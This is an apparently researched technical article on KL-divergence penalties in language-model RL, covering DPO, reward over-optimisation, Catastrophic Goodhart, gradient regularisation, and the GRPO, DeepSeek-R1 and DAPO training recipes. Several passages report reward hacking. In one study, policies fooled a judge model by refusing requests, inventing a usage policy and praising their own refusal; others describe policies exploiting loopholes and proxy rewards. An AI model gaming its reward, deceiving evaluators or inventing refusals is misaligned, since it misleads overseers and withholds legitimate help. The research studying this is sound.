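| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 2.30 nats |

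A positive $\beta$ thus caps correctness, because the optimal policy raises the log-odds of a correct answer by exactly $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy still answers this problem wrongly 55 per cent of the time, and further training can't help, because this mixture of right and wrong answers maximises the objective. At $\beta = 0.1$, the cap hardly matters for this problem, but on a problem that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts, the optimal policy is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

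The formula also multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Real language models give every string some probability, but for a long and unfamiliar proof that probability may be so small that multiplying it by 22,026 makes no practical difference. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) make the same point about a training method whose target reweights a frozen reference in this way. The method can keep or reweight the kinds of output already in the reference, but it can't add new ones.

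Two answers with the same reward also keep the relative odds they had in the reference policy. This preserves variety when both are correct, but it is less desirable when the checker makes mistakes. If the reference policy gives the right answer 8 per cent of the time and a wrong answer that the checker accepts 2 per cent of the time, then a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong at the optimum, for every value of $\beta$. A stronger penalty reduces how often the model gives an accepted answer, but not the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

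Actual training can depart from this optimum in either direction, as Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) found in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a very small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplications, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Before RL, 12.8 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different acceptable wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5 per cent. When all 64 problems had the same one, it averaged 16 per cent, though the ten runs varied a lot and half of them ended below the starting level. At a higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. Because all problems share the model's weights, accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on the others, while rejecting it makes it less likely. When the team gave each problem separate parameters, the difference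 between shared and unshared errors disappeared.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood of the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Suppose the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. At $\beta = 1$, the exponential of the reward is that probability, and the optimal policy is the reference model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. At $\beta = 0.5$, the probability is squared, as if two independent judges had both passed the text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on the safety of models that predict text, uses the same reading, in which a strong penalty gives a modest update and a weak one amounts to taking the reward almost as certain truth.

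Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This is true even if the reward measures quality perfectly and the model explores every possible response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and argue that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their evidence is that RL without a divergence term degenerates, while methods that minimise a divergence to a target without RL work about as well as RL with the penalty.

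The argument suits open-ended writing, where people want variety, better than mathematics, where they may want only the right answer. Korbak and colleagues mention that one might care only about the best output in translation and summarisation, though they think a full distribution is useful there too. They also concede that the Bayesian interpretation gives little help in choosing $\beta$. The interpretation also doesn't protect against a bad reward, because updating on false evidence produces a false posterior.

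### Preference training without reinforcement learning

The equation for the reward has a practical use. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to train on human preferences without a separate reward model and without RL. Their method, usually called DPO, starts from the assumption behind InstructGPT's reward model, that a labeller prefers response $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which nobody can compute, is the same for both and cancels. With the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, the part of the reward that remains is $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, and the loss is

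$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\,\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

DPO uses an ordinary classification loss on a fixed dataset. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

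DPO's loss still contains the reference policy and $\beta$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred response while halving that of the other, the implied probability that a labeller prefers the first response is only 53 per cent. To match a labeller who prefers it 73 per cent of the time, training has to multiply the odds between the two responses by about 22,000. A larger $\beta$ requires a smaller change in the odds for the same preference. DPO compares the model with the reference only on responses in the dataset, whereas the penalty in RL applies to responses the model currently generates. The two methods have the same optimum, but with limited data DPO has no direct control over drift on other responses.

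### How over-optimisation grows with distance

All of this takes the reward as given, but a reward model is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this happen, but human ratings were too expensive for them to plot the effect in detail.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human labellers to avoid the expense. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the "gold" standard and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised against the proxies, using both PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, and measured the gold score along the way. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy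 scores highest.

With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores closely followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ is the benefit of early optimisation and $b$ sets how soon further optimisation becomes harmful. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. By this formula, a policy trained to about 7.4 times the best KL has lost all its gains. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

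Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold score mainly to policies moving beyond the kind of text the proxy was trained on. A proxy may have learned, for instance, that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a certain length. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so optimising the proxy never lowers the expected gold score. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score began to fall at a higher KL. Larger policies did not exploit the proxy more, and the gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

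Most of these experiments used no KL penalty. When the team varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference, not on the penalty's size. A run with a penalty ended at a point that a run without one passed through earlier, so the penalty worked like early stopping. It did raise the proxy score at a given distance, but this only widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. The formula for the optimum suggests why, since $\pi^*$ has the highest proxy reward of all policies at the same KL from the reference, and the formula does not include the true reward.

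This result is compatible with InstructGPT's finding that human ratings were poor without a penalty. A penalty that works like early stopping is still useful in a run of fixed length, because it can keep the policy from passing the peak. Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be very sensitive to other training settings, and that PPO's clipping also slows drift. They also found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

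DPO can over-optimise even though it has no explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward for DPO and related methods, and found that the RL curve also fitted their win rates, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length, a common exploit, did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

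In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-standard design with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They left out the KL penalty because it had not improved performance. When policies were trained against judges that gave a score directly, the gold score rose and then fell, as it had with older models. Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring earned high gold scores by deceiving the gold judge. These policies refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and then added an assessment praising the refusal. One of them, trained from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time on a creative-writing benchmark with another model as judge. A high gold score is weak evidence of quality, because the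 gold judge is itself a proxy that a policy can learn to fool.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Gao's curves suggest that a policy close enough to the reference is safe. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some rewards no distance is close enough. They write the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. What matters is how quickly extreme values become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential:

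$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for all } t>0$$

The proof constructs a policy that almost always behaves like the reference policy but very occasionally produces a response with an enormous measured reward. If the constructed policy raises the total probability of responses with reward above a threshold $t$ to $10/t$, those responses contribute at least 10 to the average reward, however large $t$ is. In the table, the heavy-tailed reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy, and the light-tailed one with probability $e^{-t}$.

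| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a light tail, a contribution of 10 to the reward requires about 10 nats of KL, however high the threshold. With a heavy tail, the KL required falls towards zero as the threshold rises. This holds for a contribution of any size, so a policy can reach an arbitrarily high measured reward with arbitrarily little KL. If the true value $V$ is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because the policy stays so close to the reference. The catastrophe in the paper's title is a model that has an enormous measured reward but is no better than before.

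A more reassuring companion theorem shows that if $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. The factor $e^{U/\beta}$ splits into $e^{X/\beta}$ and $e^{V/\beta}$, and because $X$ and $V$ are independent, optimisation raises the value as well as the error.

The practical importance of the catastrophe is doubtful. The theorem proves that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that when $\beta$ is fixed, reward and KL will more likely both grow, which may allow the true value to grow too. The bad policies are also hard to find, because RL learns only from responses that it samples, and in the second row of the table the reference policy produces the decisive responses once in a billion attempts. A policy would have to reach them through a series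 of less extreme exploits. Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In such a run, more severe exploits raise the reward while adding little KL, and sacrificing ordinary quality may then be the easiest way to make room for them within the target.

The theorem also assumes a reward that can grow without limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as with most checks of final answers, a policy at a KL of $k$ nats can raise the average reward by at most $\sqrt{k/2}$, which is 0.07 at 0.01 nats. A model can still exploit errors in a bounded reward, but the exploits have to be frequent to raise the average much. Clipping an unbounded reward can cause problems too. In the paper's example, a stock-trading agent trained on clipped profits would get the same reward for a very large loss as for an even larger one.

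The team tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger also scored 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for the highest-scoring token sequences. Producing the best one in 1 per cent of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, although no sample of this size can rule out a rare extreme.

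But if reward models have light tails, the companion theorem seems to imply that over-optimisation should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this is because error and value are not independent. They give an example without heavy tails, in which $V$ has a standard normal distribution and the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses, but for middling ones, with $V$ between −1 and 1, its error has a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for ever higher scores then favours middling responses that the proxy happens to overrate, and the average true value falls back to zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has since extended the theory to errors that depend on the true value.

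This weakens the case that the catastrophe describes present models, but it doesn't show that the penalty prevents reward hacking. Ordinary dependent errors are enough to make optimisation harmful, and developers probably face these. In practice, the theorem shows only that a low KL does not by itself prove that a model is free of reward hacking.

Using a different divergence can fix this specific problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise making very rare responses common much more heavily than KL does. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 nats in the first row to 18.4 in the last, while KL falls almost to zero. The paper proves that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the measured reward for a broad class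 of tails, which includes some heavy ones but not power laws like the one in the table. Even where the proof applies, a reward model's ordinary mistakes can still cause harm.

### Alternatives tested in 2026

According to Lambert, the KL penalty was still the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF in 2026. Two studies from that year tested other defences against reward hacking, on the theory that the course of training matters more than the distance from the reference model.

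The larger one is *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which Johannes Ackermann and three colleagues published in February. Their idea is that hacks tend to be sharp peaks of the measured reward. A judge model might give full marks to a wrong answer with one particular arrangement of brackets, and almost any change to the answer would lose them. Good answers should be on broader hills, because a small change to a good answer usually leaves it good. Gradient regularisation therefore maximises

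$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The extra term steers training towards flat regions without holding the model near its starting point. To estimate its effect, the method calculates the gradient once at the current weights and once a small step away, and compares the two. This made each update take 150 milliseconds instead of 60, which is little beside the 7.4 seconds that generating the responses took.

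The team also studied reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but regularly replace the frozen reference with the current policy. In theory, each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so $i$ rounds have the same optimum as one round with a weaker penalty of $\beta/i$. In the earlier example, with $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy is right 45 per cent of the time after the first round, 86 per cent after the second and 98 per cent after the third.

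In practice, resets usually worked better. On Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 62.2 per cent of the time after RL with a fixed reference model and 78.1 per cent of the time with resets. No value of $\beta$ without resets did as well. Resets also helped two of the three other models, and made almost no difference to the last (82.0 against 82.5 per cent). Since the optima are the same, the improvement must come from the path that training takes. The team argues that long training between resets leads to flatter regions, and observed that the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error fell together before each reset.

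Their most informative experiment compared two rewards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One used a fixed rule to check the answer and its format. The other replaced the answer check with a small judge model, which saw the correct answer but could be fooled. The table gives the percentage of test problems that Qwen 2.5 models actually solved.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
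|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| RL, no regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| RL with KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| RL with gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and did not help the larger one. At 1.5 billion parameters, training with the judge produced a working model with the penalty and a ruined one without it. How useful the penalty is thus depends heavily on how easily a model can exploit the reward. The findings also show that Gao's result does not make the penalty useless, since few developers can measure the true reward well enough to stop training at the right moment.

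Gradient regularisation did best in all four columns and in a test on general instructions. In that test, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with it beat the reference answers 59.2 per cent of the time, against 52.8 with a KL penalty, 49.2 with resets and a penalty, and 44.2 with neither. But all the models were small, and in the mathematics experiments only the 0.5-billion-parameter results come from several runs. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have. Gradient regularisation also gives no protection from a reward that is wrong over a broad region, such as a judge that gives every long answer a high score.

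In a preliminary workshop paper from May 2026, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues found a case where gradient regularisation failed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 24,000 mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. For each weight matrix, they extracted the dominant direction of its change since the start of training, which is the single pattern that accounts for most of that change. In runs without the loophole, this direction stayed much the same between steps 20 and 80, with an average similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. In runs where the model learned the hack, the similarity was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

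As a remedy, they find the dominant directions in a short supervised run on clean data, and then keep only the part of each RL gradient that lies along those directions. The number of directions, or rank, determines how much freedom the model has. The table gives the true reward, which they measured with the loophole removed.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
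|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which also favours flat regions, only delayed the collapse, as gradient regularisation did. A loophole that works on every problem may not be a sharp peak, which would explain why both methods failed. Every run also had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which did not prevent the collapse either. The team did not report results for stronger penalties, so the experiment does not show how trusted directions compare with the best KL penalty. The comparison with the other methods is not quite even either, because only trusted directions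 used clean supervised data.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) gives stronger evidence against relying on regularisation. Models trained with RL in simulated systems of rules learned to find loopholes. Adding a KL penalty, rewarding varied output and periodically resetting the trained add-on weights all changed the results only marginally. Training kept adapting the models towards loopholes as long as the rules still rewarded them.

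## Reasoning models loosen or drop the penalty, 2024–2025

InstructGPT's KL penalty kept the policy near the text on which its reward model was reliable. This reason for the penalty became much weaker in 2024 and 2025, when developers began training models to reason through mathematics and programming problems with verifiable rewards. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution may have loopholes, but its accuracy doesn't fall as the policy moves away from earlier training text.

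Reasoning training also had to move the policy further from the starting model, and a KL penalty opposes much of that change. A reasoning model learns to write thousands of tokens of working, check its steps and start again after a mistake, which takes long runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known early example, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or more than five million answers in all.

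### GRPO's objective

Many of these runs used GRPO, the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the recent copy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$, which earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of each answer is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the earlier example with three correct answers out of eight, the standard deviation is 0.484, and dividing by it gives a correct answer an advantage of 1.29 and a wrong one −0.77. Every token in an answer shares its advantage. GRPO maximises an average that it takes first over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group, and finally over prompts. With $\rho_{i,t}$ for PPO's probability ratio at token $t$ of answer $i$, the quantity it averages is

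$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, d_{i,t}$$

where $d_{i,t}$ estimates the reverse KL divergence from the reference policy at that token:

$$d_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

The estimate $d$ is zero when the two policies give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. A token that is twice as likely under the trained policy as under the reference contributes 0.193, and one that is half as likely contributes 0.307. The 2019 method of Ziegler and colleagues would have given the second token a negative penalty. The average of $d$ over tokens sampled from the trained policy equals the reverse KL, but differentiating $d$ as GRPO does gives a biased gradient, which researchers later corrected.

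Ziegler and colleagues had subtracted the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term, so the advantages depend only on the task reward. The difference matters most for long answers. When the penalty is part of the reward, PPO's advantage for an early token also includes the penalties on all later tokens, and longer answers accumulate more of them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek suggests in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this accumulation may stop answers from growing longer, which is a drawback if longer reasoning gives better results.

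### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL directly on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token. The team skipped SFT because they suspected that human examples would limit the kinds of reasoning the model could discover. They prompted the model to give its reasoning and then an answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and correct formatting. They did not use neural reward models for reasoning because they had seen large-scale RL exploit them. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

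R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open-domain questions, which the reward did not cover.

R1-Zero shows that RL can work without a separate SFT stage, but its base model had already seen examples of answers in pretraining. DeepSeek found that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" before any RL. The Qwen 2.5 models, which many other teams used to reproduce R1-Zero, answered every question when given no prompt template. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1 per cent on five benchmarks with no template, but only 7.9 per cent with DeepSeek's. RL raised both scores to about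 40 per cent, so much of the apparent gain with DeepSeek's template came from recovering ability the model already had.

To make the reasoning readable and the model more widely useful, DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples. R1-Zero generated the reasoning, the team kept correct and readable answers, and human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 helped to put them into a conversational style.
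2. RL on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning answers, which the team sampled from the stage-2 model and filtered for correctness. The rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
4. RL for 1,700 steps on both reasoning problems and general requests.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
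|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Both SFT stages started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, according to the paper's appendix on training settings. DeepSeek used the stage-2 model to supply examples for stage 3 but did not train it further. R1's own weights therefore went through one round of SFT and then one of RL, the usual order, rather than all four stages in the list.

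R1 thus provides no evidence on whether SFT erases what a model has learned from RL. The drop from 77.9 to 59.0 between the first two columns isn't forgetting, because the stage-1 model also started from the base model, not R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the stage-1 model's lower score to the small number of examples. R1 does show that the gains from RL can pass to another model through text, since the stage-3 model scored higher on AIME than the model that wrote its reasoning examples.

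Stage 4 brought back learned reward models, for helpfulness and safety, and with them the problem of over-optimisation. The team found that the helpfulness reward could keep rising while scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. A short run limits over-optimisation in much the same way as a KL penalty, as Gao and colleagues' experiments had suggested.

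DeepSeek kept a KL penalty for R1-Zero and for R1's first RL stage, with $\beta = 0.001$, but replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero's run was long enough for 25 replacements before it ended. The team reasoned that a policy can diverge a lot from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. *DeepSeekMath* had already described a version of GRPO that updates the reference at the start of each iteration.

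A coefficient of 0.001 is a twentieth of InstructGPT's 0.02, but the penalty can still be large on long answers because KL adds up over tokens. At 0.1 nats per token, the penalty on an answer of 10,000 tokens equals the reward for a correct answer. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets the divergence to zero, so the penalty limits only how far the policy moves between replacements. No term in R1-Zero's objective therefore kept the final model near DeepSeek-V3-Base.

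Clipping restrained R1 even less. In the first RL stage, DeepSeek set $\epsilon$ to 10, so a token with a positive advantage could become eleven times as likely before clipping took effect. The team warns that a lower value can cut off the gradient for many tokens and make the model worse, while a higher one may destabilise training.

### The case for removing the penalty

Two months after R1, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed the KL term completely in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They argue that RLHF is meant to adjust a model without moving it far, whereas a model that learns long reasoning may have to diverge a lot, so the restriction is unnecessary. This explains why a penalty may slow learning, but it doesn't show that the drift is harmless, which would require tests of abilities other than mathematics.

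DAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model from near zero to 50 per cent on AIME 2024. On the same model, ordinary GRPO reached 30 per cent, and DeepSeek's recipe reached 47 per cent with twice as many steps. The team added their changes to GRPO one at a time to measure each one's contribution, but they did not measure the effect of removing the KL term. The result shows that training without a penalty can work well, but not how much removing it helped.

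One of the changes they did measure, raising only the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, also gives the policy more freedom. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. This favours tokens that are already likely. In the team's early runs, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its samples are, collapsed. Nearly identical answers to a prompt tend to earn the same reward, and when they all do, every advantage is zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group. Raising the upper limit helped to keep the entropy up.

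Liu and colleagues make a better case for dropping the penalty ($\beta = 0$). They argue that with a rule-based checker, the policy no longer has to stay near text that a reward model can score reliably. This holds as long as the checker is reliable, but it does not address the penalty's other purpose, which is to preserve abilities the model already had.

They set $\beta$ to zero throughout, so they also did not test the effect of removing the penalty. They studied two other parts of GRPO, the division by answer length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by length means that each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is discouraged only a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000, so the model drifts towards long wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves.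 Their corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops both divisions. It kept the accuracy of GRPO and made wrong answers much shorter.

Liu and colleagues cite *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) for the claim that removing the penalty may improve results. That project trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the KL term in the loss, in the reward, or in neither. The run without the KL term was the most stable, had the best average benchmark score, and showed the most growth in answer length. The benchmark scores are better evidence of improved reasoning than the growth in length, which is weak evidence because Liu and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero's code also divided the loss by answer length.

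Removing the reference model also saves memory and computation. A frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and it has to process every sampled answer. But memory alone is a modest reason to drop the penalty, because the frozen copy needs none of the gradients and optimiser data that training stores for the policy, and DeepSeek moved it out of GPU memory when it was not in use.

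The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest case of a KL penalty hindering training. The Skywork team started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained by SFT on R1's 800,000 examples, and trained it with RL in stages. In the second stage, a KL term with $\beta = 0.001$ still measured distance from the original model. The divergence fell rapidly towards zero as the policy moved back towards that model, and the AIME score stopped improving. The problem was the outdated reference, and replacing it with the model from the end of stage 1 would have removed the pull towards the original model.

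Other ablations found smaller effects. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) reports average gains of 2.4 and 1.9 points from removing the penalty on two models that could already reason. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it from GRPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model only from 53.4 to 54.0 per cent. Developers also remained divided over whether to use the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists Xiaomi's MiMo among the projects that dropped it, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept it and still improved substantially.

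### Prolonged training with a moving reference

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a method from researchers at NVIDIA, keeps the penalty but changes the reference during training. RL with a fixed reference tends to stall after a few hundred steps. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later revised), this happens because the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective. ProRL therefore resets the reference periodically, and each time it also clears the optimiser's state, the running averages of past gradients that influence each new step.

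*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related NVIDIA report by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, describes how the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Like Skywork's model, it had already learned from R1's examples. The team used a $\beta$ of 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's value, with DAPO's looser clipping. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours.

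Towards the end of the first run, the score on Codeforces problems dropped sharply. The team reset the reference and the optimiser, continued with the same settings, and scores rose again. They made further resets when scores fell or stopped improving. The final model gained 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on code and 54.8 on logic puzzles, although part of the logic gain came from learning to put answers in the required format. Since each reset changed both the reference and the optimiser, we can't tell which had held training back.

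The team also compared GRPO with and without the small penalty. Without it, entropy fell sharply early in training. The penalty reduced the drop, but so did DAPO's clipping and a bonus for varied output, each used without a KL term. The experiment supports using some measure against entropy collapse, but not necessarily a KL penalty.

The NVIDIA team suggest that the arguments for removing the penalty often apply to base models without SFT, and that models already able to reason well benefit from staying near their starting point. Skywork's result counts against this explanation, because its model had also learned to reason through SFT and the penalty still blocked progress. The two results more likely differ because Skywork's $\beta$ was ten times as large and its reference stayed fixed.

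A moving reference protects old abilities less than a fixed one. If the model loses its French before a reset, the new reference has lost it too, and the penalty then slightly discourages the model from recovering it. The resets in these runs helped the model keep learning but did not protect it against forgetting.

### Sparse rewards and reused batches

In some conditions, GRPO without a KL term fails to learn even the task it is training on. In *Target Policy Optimization*, published in April, Kaddour (2026) trained two-layer transformers from scratch on the toy task of reversing a sequence made up of two symbols. The model received a reward only if the whole sequence was right. At length 10, random guessing succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, so at first fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight answers contained a success. The table gives the percentage of sequences with any mistake after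 training.

| Sequence length | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with KL term | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| GRPO without KL term | 66.6 | 92.5 | over 95 | over 95 |

The KL term in this experiment, with $\beta = 0.04$, measured distance from the rollout policy, the copy that had just generated the batch, rather than from a fixed reference. The networks had no pretrained abilities to preserve. The KL term acted more like PPO's clipping, because it limited how far the policy moved while training on one batch.

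The penalty for moving away from the rollout policy mattered because GRPO went through each batch several times. On the first pass, the policy and the rollout policy are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. The few groups that contain a success then change weights that all prompts share, which can also shift the policy on groups where every answer failed. The advantages in those groups are all zero, but on later passes the penalty pulls the policy back. With 32 answers per prompt and four passes, the error at length 8 rose from 6.3 to 29.7 per cent when Kaddour excluded groups with identical rewards from the loss. With a single pass, where this penalty should do almost nothing, the error was 4.3 per cent.

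DAPO also excludes groups in which all answers succeed or all fail, yet its AIME score rose from 42 to 50 per cent when it added this step. The two results are compatible because DAPO has no KL term, so such groups would contribute nothing to its gradient, and it replaces them by sampling more prompts until the batch is full of groups with both correct and incorrect answers. It also starts from a pretrained model that already solves some of the training problems.

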